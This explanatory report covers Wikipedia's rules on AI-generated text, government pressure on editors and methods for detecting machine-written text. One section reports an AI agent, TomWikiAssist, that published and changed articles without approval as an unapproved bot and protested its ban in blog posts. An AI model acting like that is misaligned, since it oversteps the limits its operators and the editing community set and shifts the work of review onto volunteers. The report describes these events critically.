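A government can attack the editors, the Foundation or readers' access. In 2013, France's domestic intelligence agency made a volunteer in Paris delete an article about a military radio station, but an editor in Switzerland restored it. Pressure on one editor often fails when others live beyond the government's reach, but this doesn't protect the editor under pressure. *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the Internet* (2026) reports that repressive governments have sent volunteer editors to penal colonies, and that the Foundation is expanding its human rights team to protect editors from harassment, surveillance and retaliation.

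The Foundation is easier to find than Wikipedia's editors, and courts can give it orders. In October 2024 it obeyed a Delhi High Court order to take down the English article about a defamation suit that the Indian news agency ANI had brought against the Foundation. Editors could not restore the page, even by consensus, until India's Supreme Court overturned the order in May 2025.

Pressure has grown in the United States, where the Foundation is based. In 2025, two House Republicans opened an investigation and asked the Foundation for information that could identify editors. They said they were investigating organised manipulation of articles, including those about Israel. *Wikipedia founders face backlash over push to rewrite ‘Gaza genocide’ entry* (2025), published by the left-wing outlet NationofChange, presents the investigation as a threat to volunteers who had criticised Israel. Both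 concerns are reasonable. Knowing who runs each account would help investigators find coordinated ones, but it would also expose honest editors to reprisals and might drive them away from the subjects that most need debate.

By December 2026 Wilmot was counting the Trump administration among the governments that had attacked the site. The Foundation's response has been partly political. Bernadette Meehan, a former US ambassador to Chile, became its chief executive in January 2026, and the Foundation has been increasing its lobbying budget.

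China has restricted access to Wikipedia since 2004, and it blocked the Chinese-language edition in 2015 and every edition in 2019. Some editors in China still took part, and in September 2021 the Foundation banned several of the Chinese edition's administrators after an investigation into "infiltration concerns". Later reporting alleged that they had promoted a pro-Beijing viewpoint, interfered in elections for administrator and harassed other volunteers, in one case physically. The Foundation had waited for volunteers to act in Croatia, but this time it acted itself. It could do so because the bans concerned conduct and safety, which are within its powers, rather than the wording of articles.

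Supporters of a government can also bypass Wikipedia's editors, because its licence lets anyone copy and change the text. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (2025) compares the Russian Wikipedia with an altered copy made by people in Russia. The original's editors still control their own pages but not the copy, so a developer who collects Russian text for an AI model has to check which of the two it came from.

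## Human authorship: the rules on machine-written text and the case for and against them

Developers who use Wikipedia to train or check a model may also need to know whether people wrote the text. Programs have written some of Wikipedia's text since 2002, though by a simpler method than a language model uses. The English Wikipedia's editors had no rule on language models when ChatGPT appeared, but they have since banned most uses of them in articles. Other language editions have made different choices.

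### Bots that fill in templates

In 2002 a program called rambot turned American census data into short Wikipedia articles about towns, cities and counties. The most productive later program is Lsjbot, which the Swedish academic Sverker Johansson built to write about species and places. By mid-2014 it had created about 2.7 million articles across the Swedish edition and two editions in languages of the Philippines, Cebuano and Waray.

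A bot of this kind inserts the values from one row of a database into a template that a person has written in advance. If the row for a lake contains "Norway" and "212", the bot writes that the lake is in Norway and lies 212 metres above sea level, and cites the database in a footnote. A mistake in the database produces a wrong article, and a mistake in the template produces the same wrong sentence thousands of times. But the operator can trace either mistake to its source and rerun the bot to correct it. Editors must approve a bot before it runs, and its operator must supervise it.

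Critics of Lsjbot mostly objected that its articles were short and repetitive, and that it gave small Wikipedia editions far more pages than their editors could look after. The Cebuano edition has about six million articles, nearly all written by the bot, and very few active editors.

A language model doesn't link each sentence to a database field. When it produces a wrong height for the lake, no template or table contains the mistake, so correcting one article doesn't correct the others.

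### From no rule to a ban

Six days after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the long-time editor Richard Knipel used it to draft the article "Artwork title". Wikipedia's information page on large language models lists it as a surviving article that began as raw model output. Another early tester got a decent overview of "weaponized incompetence", but its citations were invented.

Two proposals for a general policy failed in 2023, the second of which was one sentence long. Wikipedia's proposed large language model policy would have required editors to check a model's output by hand, including its references, and disclose which model they had used. Anyone could have removed text that broke the rule. This would have allowed machine-written text that somebody had checked and taken responsibility for, which is roughly what opponents of a ban still want. At the time, some editors thought a ban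 was too harsh because chatbots made them more productive.

In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation began testing short AI-generated summaries of articles. Editors called the feature a "ghastly idea" and objected that a model's mistakes would damage trust in the site. The Foundation halted the test the same month.

Editors then made three rules of their own in eight months. In August 2025 they gave administrators a new ground for *speedy deletion*, the removal of a page without prior discussion. Deleting an article usually takes a seven-day discussion, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*, while a chatbot can produce another article in a minute. The new ground covers pages with signs that nobody reviewed them, such as a chatbot's remarks to its user or references that cannot exist. Anyone can avoid it by deleting the chatbot's remarks and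 keeping plausible references. According to the information page, its conditions are technical and seldom apply. Ilyas Lebleu, founder of the volunteer group WikiProject AI Cleanup, called speedy deletion a "band-aid".

The second rule became a guideline on November 24, 2025, according to Willison (2025). Its two sentences said that language models can be useful but should not be used to generate new articles "from scratch". It did not mention additions to existing articles. The meaning of "from scratch" was also debatable, since someone who gives a chatbot three news stories and asks for an article has supplied some of the material.

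Lebleu proposed a replacement, and editors accepted it on March 20, 2026. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that complaints to administrators increasingly concerned language models and that editors were overwhelmed. News reports put the vote at 44 to 2 or 40 to 2. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, mentions more than 40 editors, which fits both counts. On either count, the voters were a tiny share of the edition's active editors.

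### What the English ban covers

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models (LLMs) prohibits "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions. Editors may use an LLM to suggest changes to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions.

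The wording of the first exception soon became narrower. The text that editors adopted allowed "refinements", but a week later Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted a version that allows only "basic copyedits". According to the information page, which explains the rule but isn't itself a rule, this means correcting spelling, punctuation and formatting, and occasionally removing a redundant phrase or splitting a long sentence. Anything that needs real rephrasing counts as rewriting.

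Suppose an editor has written three paragraphs about Ida Korsund, the invented chemist. The editor may ask a model to find spelling mistakes or point out where the article repeats itself. The editor may also ask for ideas or an outline, though the page warns that the answers are unreliable. The editor may not paste in a biography that the model wrote from the obituary and some notes. The editor also may not have the model rewrite the paragraphs to read more smoothly, even if the new version keeps every fact.

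An editor who uses a model to translate an article must know the other language well enough to confirm that the translation is accurate, remove anything the model invented and check the original article's sources, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

The rule also lets editors act without first finding a specific false or unsupported sentence if an article's text certainly or almost certainly came from a model. According to the information page, whoever adds or restores the text must show that it meets the content policies.

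### Removing a whole series of edits

A person who has pasted in chatbot text once has often done so many times. By early June 2026 editors had adopted a further rule for such cases. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets them undo a series of edits without reviewing each one, if one of the following applies:

- an administrator has blocked the person for using AI;
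- the person is inactive, which means no more than five edits to articles in the last 30 days;
- the person admits using AI and agrees to the clean-up;
- editors have agreed on a noticeboard that removal is appropriate.

If a block is still active, the blocked person must have had time to appeal, usually about a week, and must not have an appeal pending. The edits must also match the timing and pattern of others that editors have judged very likely to be machine-written. If the person is the only significant author of an article, an editor can tag the whole page for deletion. If nobody removes the tag within five days, an uninvolved administrator checks that the conditions are met and deletes the page.

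Anyone can restore the text, but whoever does so becomes responsible for it and has to check all of it against its sources. This makes removal easy, but the definition of inactivity is a weakness. Someone who edits one article a week counts as inactive, and may not notice a five-day deletion tag.

### The German rule

The German Wikipedia banned machine-written text five weeks before the English one, after a vote that ended on February 15, 2026. Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026), by the association that supports Wikipedia in Germany, quotes the principle that contributors must "write their own encyclopedic texts". The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) gives the details. The two bans are similar for articles but differ elsewhere:

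| | English Wikipedia | German Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or rewriting articles | Banned | Banned |
| Correcting spelling and grammar | Allowed on one's own text | Allowed |
| Translating from another edition | Allowed with checks | Allowed with checks |
| Talk-page comments | Strongly discouraged; editors may hide obvious cases | Banned |
| Research and finding errors | Allowed | Allowed, with manual checks |
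| Evidence for sanctions | More than style alone | Very clear evidence; no block in case of doubt |
| How editors adopted it | Consensus of a few dozen | Vote, 208 to 108 |

The German rule also bans tools that make edits without a person reviewing each one, and lets administrators permanently block repeat offenders. Both the German and English editions allow quick deletion of articles that nobody reviewed.

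Several opponents argued that a change as far-reaching as the ban should need a two-thirds majority. That would have required 211 of the 316 votes cast, and the ban would have fallen three short. Others objected that no detection method was good enough to enforce the ban. Even some supporters thought that extending it to talk pages went too far.

### Why some rules passed and others failed

The English edition took more than three years to agree on a ban, although most editors involved saw a serious problem early on. *Failed comprehensiveness, successful minimalism*, published in *AI & Society*, follows the debates from 2022 to 2025 and attributes the delay to what Froneman calls the *comprehensiveness trap*. When a rule tries to cover every use of language models, editors who agree on the danger reject it over different details. Narrow rules about harm that everyone can see, such as pages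 nobody has reviewed, can pass because they leave the harder questions for later.

A hypothetical example shows how the trap could work. Suppose 5% of editors find any given clause unacceptable, objecting to one clause makes an editor no more or less likely to object to another, and anyone who rejects one clause opposes the whole proposal. A rule with one clause would have 95% support, and a rule with ten would have 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In practice the same people often object to several clauses, so support would fall less.

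The second proposal of 2023 failed even though it was only one sentence long. That sentence made four demands: to check the text, check the references, disclose the use of a model and name the model. If the argument is right, the number of demands matters rather than the length of the text.

The ban of March 2026 is a harder test of the argument, because it came after the period that Froneman studied. It covers far more than the rule it replaced, yet almost nobody opposed it. The ban refutes the argument that only minimal rules can pass if "minimal" means narrow in scope, but not if it means having few points to dispute. The ban has one main requirement and leaves the details of translation to another page. It doesn't require disclosure, and Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles* notes that it doesn't specify how editors will enforce it.

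But editors may have changed their minds. Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026) report in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* that Lebleu told 404 Media that "holdouts of cautious optimism" were turning to "genuine worry". In the invented example, if the share of editors who reject each clause fell from 5% to 1%, a ten-clause rule would have about 90% support, and the trap would hardly matter. The result of the March discussion fits both explanations. To tell them apart, somebody would have to offer a long and a short version of the rule to similar groups of editors at the same time.

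The German vote supports the part of Froneman's argument about communities that decide by consensus. The German policy covers articles, talk pages, images, sources and blocks, and a third of the voters opposed it. That much opposition could well have blocked it on the English edition, but it needed only a simple majority and passed comfortably. The rule on presumptive removal is also long and detailed, but English editors adopted it through a request for comment. Most of its details were already familiar because it resembles an existing procedure for people who repeatedly copy copyrighted text.

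A reference work with an editor-in-chief mostly avoids this problem, because one person can issue a long rule and change it the next month. A work that decides by consensus would do better to start with the cases of machine-written text that nobody defends.

### The argument for a ban

The argument for excluding machine-written text has three premises:

1. Such text often breaks the content policies.
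2. Reviewing it takes longer than producing it.
3. Volunteers therefore can't judge each text on its merits.

The opposing view is that only the text's accuracy and whether somebody answers for it should matter. A sentence that matches its source is equally useful to a reader whether a person or a program wrote it. Existing policies forbid false and unsupported claims, and the information page acknowledges that the ban is "not strictly necessary" for removing them.

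There is good evidence that machine-written text often breaks the policies. Wiki Education found that more than two-thirds of the articles flagged as AI-written failed verification. The information page adds an example in which somebody told Google's Gemini that "greater-toothed pademelons", an invented species, live in Queensland's wildlife preserves. Gemini's reply confirmed this and described the animals as shy and nocturnal. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but Jimmy Wales told AFP that he still considers the problem "very, very bad" (*Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*), which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Even a high failure rate justifies removing only the text that fails, just as newcomers are not banned because their own writing often fails.

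The case for a ban therefore depends more on how much work reviewers have to do. The information page describes an informal social contract in which editors put real effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. A long, orderly article used to be some evidence that its author had spent time on the subject, but it no longer is, because a chatbot can produce one quickly.

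Supporters of the rival view can answer that the author should do the work, either by quoting sources, as at Wiki Education, or by checking the text and disclosing the use of AI, as in the 2023 proposal. But a person who pastes in a chatbot's article without reading it can as easily write "I checked this". Disclosure helps with honest people who are willing to check, and they cause the fewest problems. Quotations are better because a reviewer can test them.

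The third premise, that volunteers can't judge each text on its merits, is strongest when one person has added a great deal. Suppose somebody used a chatbot to write 100 articles, an editor needs an hour to check each one, and a third of them are sound, roughly the share in Wiki Education's audit. Checking them all takes 100 hours, while removing them all at three minutes each takes five but loses 33 sound articles. Editors save nearly three hours for each sound article lost. That is worthwhile if somebody could write a replacement in less time or if few readers wanted the article, but not if the subject is important and no one else is likely to write about it.

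Even with the ban, editors still have to judge case by case whether a model wrote the text. According to a footnote on the information page, they "very often" can't be certain, but there are also many clear cases, such as when the author of many articles says, when asked, that the articles are AI-generated. The ban saves a lot of work in the clear cases. In the others, editors must either read the sources, as they would have to under the rival view anyway, or risk accusing someone unfairly.

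In an online discussion called *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a Wikipedia editor with 16 years' experience says they were wrongly accused of adding AI-generated text to an article and failed to get redress from the Arbitration Committee or the Foundation. This is one side of an unresolved dispute, but I would expect such mistakes when people judge by wording. The English Wikipedia guideline warns that some people naturally write like a language model, and tells editors to consider whether the text follows the content policies before they impose sanctions.

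Some supporters value human authorship for itself. The influential editor Barkeep49 told Adair that it is "important to Wikipedians that our content be written by humans", and hoped that readers would come to see the advantages. David Lovett, another veteran, thought the rule wasn't strict enough. This preference has a practical basis for someone who uses Wikipedia to check a model's output, because text that the model wrote is a poor independent check on it, even if the text is accurate.

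### Editors who write in a second language

The ban hurts people who struggle to write in English more than fluent writers, who lose only a convenience. A Norwegian historian who knows Korsund's history well but writes awkward English loses the easiest way to turn good research into publishable prose. The historian may ask a model to correct the grammar but not to rephrase a clumsy paragraph, and rephrasing is usually what second-language writing needs.

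The information page advises people with limited English to write their talk page comments with a machine translation tool rather than a chatbot. It warns that translation tools also make errors, sometimes serious ones, especially in languages with little digital text. The advice makes some sense because a translation tool has a narrower task and fewer chances to add material. But translation services increasingly run on language models themselves, so a product's name is becoming a less reliable guide to its risk.

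The historian could write the article in Norwegian for the Norwegian edition, then use a model to translate it into English under the translation exception. The result might be nearly the same as the English text a model would write directly from the historian's notes, which the ban excludes. Writing in Norwegian first does give others a complete original to compare with the translation, but it's a lot of extra work for someone whose facts were right from the beginning.

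Editors could reduce this burden without giving up the ban. They could let people submit a human-written original in any language with a machine translation into English, or have fluent volunteers polish awkward but well-sourced drafts. The second option would add to volunteers' work, which the ban is meant to reduce. Froneman likewise sees an unresolved tension between protecting reliability and making it easier to write about neglected subjects.

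### WikiVault on the Korean Wikipedia

The Korean Wikipedia has tried an approach close to the rival view. Since spring 2025 its editors have had WikiVault, a writing tool based on a language model. A Korean editor developed it with funding from the local association, Wikimedia Korea. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) examines roughly its first ten months through edit histories and interviews with ten users. The study isn't fully independent, since one author's contact address contains the user name of WikiVault's inventor.

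Editors have to switch WikiVault on in their account settings. They choose an English article, and WikiVault finds the Korean equivalents of its links and templates, has a language model translate the text, repairs the formatting and shows both versions side by side. The editor corrects the translation and publishes it, and WikiVault marks the edit with a public tag. Editors insisted during testing that responsibility stays with the person, so WikiVault displays a notice that users must review the result. It can also search the web and draft a new article, but people seldom used this. One editor who tried it for an article on a Korean stew found that the draft relied on blogs that Wikipedia doesn't accept.

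Only 55 people used WikiVault in the study period, but they had a large effect:

| | Whole edition | With WikiVault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits | 1,513,717 | 9,566 | 0.6% |
| New articles | 68,642 | 7,607 | 11.1% |
| Added text, in millions of bytes | 814 | 220 | 27.0% |

WikiVault users created an average of 138 articles each. Their edits with the tool added about 23,000 bytes each, compared with about 400 for other edits. Nearly four-fifths of the users had made more than 1,000 edits before first trying WikiVault, so most knew the rules. The tool also helped a few people who might otherwise have contributed less. One newcomer said he might have dropped out while learning Wikipedia's formatting, and another user said that being neurodivergent made it particularly hard to start an article from nothing.

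Review didn't keep up with the translations. One experienced editor usually published translations at once and planned to check them later. Another editor counted 3,366 articles in the category for unreviewed translations. Editors listed WikiVault's articles separately and formed a team to work through them, but the backlog persisted. One user feared that somebody would propose banning AI altogether, and suggested a limit instead. On February 23, 2026, eight days after the German vote ended, the edition limited how much each person could use the tool each day.

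This strongly supports the premise that reviewing takes longer than producing, because it happened even with experienced editors, a purpose-built tool and a fairly easy task. It also counts against the view that only a ban can deal with the problem. The tags showed editors how much machine-translated text they had and who was adding it, so they could use actual figures in their discussions and slow the additions. Song and colleagues credit the tags, the restricted access and the community's having built the tool itself. The English edition has none of these advantages with chatbot text, which mostly arrives unmarked from people the editors don't know.

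The study didn't measure the articles' accuracy. The nearest evidence is that new WikiVault articles were 13.6 percentage points more likely than similar new articles to have text removed in the week they were created. The difference shrank to two points a week later. Editors may have removed text because they found faults, or authors may have been tidying up their own translations after publishing them.

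Even a perfect translation repeats the mistakes of the original. One user said that checking every English source from Korea was often impractical and that "ultimately, you have to trust it". Walden and colleagues found no support in the cited source for about a quarter of the claims they checked in English biographies. Korean translations of those articles would contain the same unsupported claims, and a reader who compared the two editions could mistake their agreement for confirmation. Under the English rule, translators are supposed to check the original's sources, which some WikiVault users did not do.

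The translations carried over English editors' choices as well. One administrator noticed more people treating the English edition's style and layout as correct, although Korean editors had agreed on different standards. For example, an English article may call an athlete one of the world's best if a source does, but the administrator thought this broke the Korean edition's neutrality rule. Editors responded by holding events for writing about Korean subjects, and the rate of new articles with no English counterpart stayed fairly stable.

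### Faulty translations elsewhere

The English and German bans both allow language models to be used for translation, which looks like the safest use because the result can be compared with the original. However, translators paid by the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit organisation, used language models to translate Wikipedia articles, and by March 2026 editors on the English Wikipedia had found errors that the translations had introduced. Having the original helps only if someone who reads both languages compares the two texts line by line, and people paid to produce translations have a reason to start the next one instead.

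Machine-written text is most dangerous where few people know the language. Kenneth Wehr, a non-native speaker who administered the Greenlandic Wikipedia, put the whole edition up for discussion because faulty AI-supported translations were flooding it. Wikimedia Deutschland reports that the edition has since closed. It also describes an editor of the edition in Kannada, a language of South India, who calls AI-assisted writing a "game changer" but wants people to check and source every article. Both editions needed many new articles, but the Greenlandic one had too few fluent readers to notice bad ones. A ban would have needed those same readers to enforce it.

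### An agent that edited on its own

In early March 2026, English Wikipedia editors discovered TomWikiAssist, an account run by an AI agent, which is a language model that can take actions such as opening web pages and publishing text. The agent had created several articles and changed others without a person approving each edit. According to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, the articles it created included "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight", both about methods of controlling AI systems. After editors banned it, the agent complained in blog posts, writing in one that "the edits cited verifiable sources".

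That sentence is the simplest form of the rival view, but given Wiki Education's audit, it doesn't even establish that the articles are accurate. Someone would still have had to read the sources to check them, and an agent can produce new articles at any hour. Lebleu told Adair that an agent can cause disruption on a much larger scale than a person can, even one with a chatbot.

The agent also failed the other half of the test, that somebody must answer for the text. A block or a warning works on a person who wants to keep an account or a reputation, but an agent's operator can open another account and may never have read the articles. Editors didn't need the March 20 ban to deal with this, because the rules already prohibited unapproved bots and the November 2025 guideline covered new articles. Lsjbot created millions of pages without a person writing each one, but editors knew who ran it,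 where its facts came from and whom to ask about errors.

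## Detection: how much text is machine-written, and how anyone can tell

Most people who paste chatbot text into Wikipedia don't disclose it, so editors can enforce a ban only if they can recognise the text. They look for signs of machine writing themselves or run the text through an AI detector. Both methods misclassify some text, which can lead to unfair accusations and distort estimates of how much of Wikipedia came from a model.

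### How AI Cleanup works

WikiProject AI Cleanup began in December 2023, when several editors on Wikipedia's Discord server noticed the same phrasing habits in some strange articles. Lebleu, a co-founder, described its work to IEEE Spectrum in October 2026. Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026) is a French summary of the interview, which software wrote and published without human review. It gives examples of early signs, including the phrase "stands as a testament" and sections explaining why the subject is important. The editors tested their suspicion that the text was machine-written by asking ChatGPT for similar text. According to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, they reproduced the style, and the catchphrases they collected helped them find the most blatant cases quickly.

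The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, describes the procedure that the group now recommends:

1. Use odd wording or formatting to pick out sentences worth checking.
2. Open the cited sources and see whether they support those sentences.
3. Find out who added the text, with tools such as WikiBlame that search an article's old versions. Then look at the article's first version and the person's other recent additions.
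4. Talk to the person, explain the rules and, if in doubt, ask how they wrote the text.
5. Correct or remove the text, or ask for help on a public noticeboard for AI problems.

The second step matters most for accuracy. In the article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*, a machine-written passage cited a German and a French publication. Both were real but off the subject, and the French one was about a different organism. Lebleu told IEEE Spectrum that invented references have become rarer because chatbots can now search for real ones, but that citations that don't support the claim are extremely common. This matches what Wiki Education found in its students' articles.

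The speed of an account's edits is another clue. Lebleu gives the example of someone publishing five articles of several thousand words each within five minutes. That is faster than anyone can type, though a person could have written the articles offline over several weeks. Editors also watch for new accounts that rapidly rewrite dozens of unrelated articles. Some of the people behind these accounts want to reach the number of edits required to edit protected pages, and a chatbot makes harmless-looking edits easy to produce.

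Editors can safely rule out a chatbot for anything written before ChatGPT's release, so older edits show how a person wrote without one. If someone already used bold type and bulleted lists heavily in 2019, the same habits in 2026 are weak evidence of chatbot use.

### Signs in the text, and how they changed

Wikipedia's advice page "Signs of AI writing" lists signs that editors have noticed in machine-written text. It attributes many of them to models favouring statistically likely text. A model tends to replace an unusual fact with a more common, flattering phrase, so "inventor of the first train-coupling device" might become "a revolutionary titan of industry".

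The signs have changed as developers released new models:

| Period | Typical words | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024 | delve, tapestry, testament, pivotal | Closing summaries; "it's important to note"; apologies from the chatbot |
| Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | align with, fostering, showcasing, vibrant | From February 2025, stray codes where ChatGPT had displayed a link |
| Mid-2025 onwards | emphasizing, enhance, highlighting | Lists of media outlets that covered the subject; opinions credited to sources that may not hold them |

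The periods overlap, and a single word from the list doesn't prove that a chatbot wrote the text. "Delve" was the best-known sign in 2023 but had become rare by 2025. Lebleu says the signs became more structural that year. For example, chatbots often group things in threes, and say what a subject isn't before saying what it is. People do both too, so editors look for many signs in the same text.

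Careless copying from a chatbot still leaves plain traces. In May 2026 a draft about a type of accounting contained hidden instructions to its author on how to submit it, and another draft contained citation codes from Grok, xAI's chatbot. Chatbots also often format text in Markdown, which marks bold type with asterisks, whereas Wikipedia's markup uses apostrophes. Markdown alone is weaker evidence, because many people, including programmers, use it every day.

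ChatGPT often adds a tag with its own name to the web addresses it supplies. The tag is nearly conclusive evidence that ChatGPT found the source, but it doesn't prove that ChatGPT wrote the sentence citing it, because an editor may have written the sentence and only asked for a reference.

References can also reveal that a text is machine-written. In one example from the advice page, ChatGPT supported a statement about Ohm's law with a 1967 paper by C. L. Fortescue, who had died more than 30 years earlier. The paper's identification number led to a different article. But human editors have also added irrelevant references. Between 2018 and 2023, a confusing feature of Wikipedia's editing software led many people to insert unrelated medical papers by accident. For example, a list of Disney television films cited a study of rat livers.

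The advice page also lists signs that don't work, including perfect grammar, formal vocabulary and bland prose. Missing citations don't work either, because more than 570,000 articles carry a tag asking for citations, and most of them are older than chatbots.

### Two kinds of detector

To build a *trained classifier*, developers collect texts they know people wrote and texts they know models wrote, then adjust a neural network until its scores separate the two. Pangram, the detector that Wiki Education uses, was built this way. A classifier can learn patterns that nobody has described, but it may do badly on text from a model whose output wasn't in its training examples.

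A *perplexity-based* detector doesn't need labelled examples. It runs the text through a language model and records how probable the model considered each word, given the words before it. If those probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A text's perplexity is 4 if every word has a probability of one in four, and 20 if every word has a probability of one in twenty. Chatbots mostly choose likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity.

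The subject also affects perplexity, because an article about an obscure beetle contains unlikely words whoever wrote it. Binoculars, an open-source detector, corrects for this by using two language models. It divides the text's perplexity by a measure of how unlikely one model's predictions for the same text are under the other model. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. Wikipedia may still be difficult for this method, because most models have trained on it and could therefore assign low perplexity to an old, human-written article.

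*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared two detectors, Binoculars and a free version of Pangram. On English text written entirely by models, Pangram caught 72.0% and Binoculars 72.7%. On 258 texts that people had written together with a model, Pangram flagged 94.2% and Binoculars 34.1%. The choice of detector therefore matters a great deal for Wikipedia if many editors rework a chatbot's draft before publishing it.

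### How often a flag is right

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, and somebody runs it on 10,000 texts:

| | 5% machine-written | 20% machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written texts | 500 | 2,000 |
| Machine-written texts flagged | 400 | 1,600 |
| Human-written texts | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| Human-written texts flagged | 95 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are right | 81% | 95% |

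As with vandalism, the same detector's flags are less reliable when machine-written text is rarer. If only 1% of the texts were machine-written, the detector would correctly flag 80 texts and wrongly flag 99 human-written ones, so most of its flags would be wrong. An editor should therefore trust a flag on a new account's long article more than the same flag on the work of a group that seldom uses chatbots.

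The same arithmetic applies to people who judge by eye. The advice page cites a 2025 preprint in which heavy users of language models judged correctly about 90% of the time whether AI had generated an article. The advice page concludes that if such a person tags ten pages as AI-generated, one tag is probably wrong. Assuming the person is 90% accurate on both human and machine writing, that would be right if half the pages they checked were machine-written. If only 5% were, checking 10,000 pages would produce 450 correct tags and 950 wrong ones.

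Most people do worse than that. In a 2025 study of German theses, readers recognised 57% of the AI texts and mistook 36% of the human ones for AI. People who seldom use language models do only slightly better than chance.

### From the flagged share to the real share

The share of texts that a detector flags is usually not the share that a machine wrote. It leaves out the machine-written texts that the detector missed, and it includes human-written ones that the detector flagged by mistake. If *specificity* is one minus the false positive rate, then

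flagged share = real share × sensitivity + (1 − real share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the real share gives

real share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the 5% column above, the detector flags 495 of the 10,000 texts, or 4.95%. The formula gives (0.0495 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0395 ÷ 0.79, which is 5%.

The accuracy of this estimate depends on the accuracy of both error rates. If the false positive rate was 3%, the same 4.95% would mean that about 2.5% of the texts were machine-written. If the false positive rate was 1% but the detector caught only 60% of machine-written texts, the real share would be 6.7%. When machine-written text is rare, a small mistake about the false positive rate can halve or double the estimate.

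### Estimates for Wikipedia

The first widely cited estimate came from *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024). Brooks and colleagues ran two detectors, Binoculars and the commercial GPTZero, on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024, with thresholds set to give 1% false positives. The detectors flagged over 5% of the articles as machine-written, and the paper presents its results as lower bounds. The figure is now useful mainly as history, because chatbots and the way people use them have changed so much since.

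Lebleu's more recent figures come from work with the company that makes the detector Pangram. It flagged about 20% of new English articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15% to 16% in early 2026. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2024 estimate of just over 5%, because they come from a different detector and include drafts, many of which never become articles.

Le Fil IA reports that Pangram produced no false positives on text from before ChatGPT, so Lebleu treats the figures as a cautious minimum. Visokay and colleagues provide some independent support. They ran the commercial version, Pangram 4, on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two.

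With practically no false positives, the formula becomes the flagged share divided by the sensitivity. Pangram's sensitivity on new Wikipedia articles is unknown, but other results in Visokay and colleagues give a rough estimate. On RAID, a benchmark of English texts, Pangram 4 caught 96% of the machine-written texts that the free version had caught and 64% of those it had missed. Since the free version caught 72%, Pangram 4 caught about 87% overall. At that rate, if 20% of new articles and drafts were flagged, about 23% would be machine-written, and if 15.5% were flagged, about 18% would be. Most of the RAID texts came from models of around 2023, so the detector may miss more of what newer models write.

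Nobody knows why the flagged share fell. Wikipedia's new rules may have discouraged people from posting machine-written pages, or newer models may write text that Pangram misses more often. If a quarter of new pages were machine-written in both periods, a fall in Pangram's sensitivity from 80% to 62% would be enough to lower the flagged share from 20% to 15.5%. The English ban can't explain much of the change, because editors adopted it only on March 20, 2026, but the weaker guideline of November 2025 could have had some effect. Someone could separate the two explanations by having current models write test articles every few months and checking how many Pangram catches.

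All these estimates are for new pages. Most of Wikipedia's text is older, so the machine-written share of the whole encyclopedia must be much lower. If a tenth of an edition's articles were new and a fifth of those were machine-written, the machine-written ones would make up 2% of all its articles. None of these figures include chatbot text that people add to older articles, which would raise the total.

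### The web as a whole

The study by Visokay and colleagues, from October 2026, is much larger. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use as training data. The pages came from 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. The researchers corrected for detector errors in four steps:

1. They ran the free version of Pangram on every page and Binoculars on the pages with English text.
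2. They treated every flag on a page from before 2022 as a false positive, because language models had produced very little of the web by then. This gave them false positive rates for different kinds of page.
3. They estimated sensitivity from collections of texts whose origin was known, leaving out any that the detector had trained on.
4. They combined all this in a statistical model, which extends the formula above to two detectors and many groups of pages. They then weighted the groups to match the whole archive.

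The second step made a large difference. The researchers had set the free version of Pangram to give 1% false positives on test texts, but on real pages from before 2022 it wrongly flagged 4.5% of those in English only and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. Without a correction, these pages would have counted as machine-written even though they predate ChatGPT. The mistakes clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page layouts triggered the detector more than the writing did.

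The third step excludes texts from the collection that the free version of Pangram was trained on, because the detector did almost perfectly on them. Including them would have raised its estimated sensitivity from 72.5% to 89.9% and lowered the estimate of machine-written text by about a fifth.

After these corrections, about 24% of the pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages without English. These figures may be slightly low, because the two detectors tend to miss the same texts and the statistical model does not account for this.

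Visokay and colleagues also ranked websites by how many other sites link to them, giving more weight to links from well-connected sites. On the highest-ranked sites, 11.6% of pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text, compared with 27.5% on the lowest-ranked ones, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. The gap stayed almost the same when the researchers compared pages with similar languages, lengths and types of web address. Well-known institutions may check their text more carefully or simply have more old pages, but the study can't show which.

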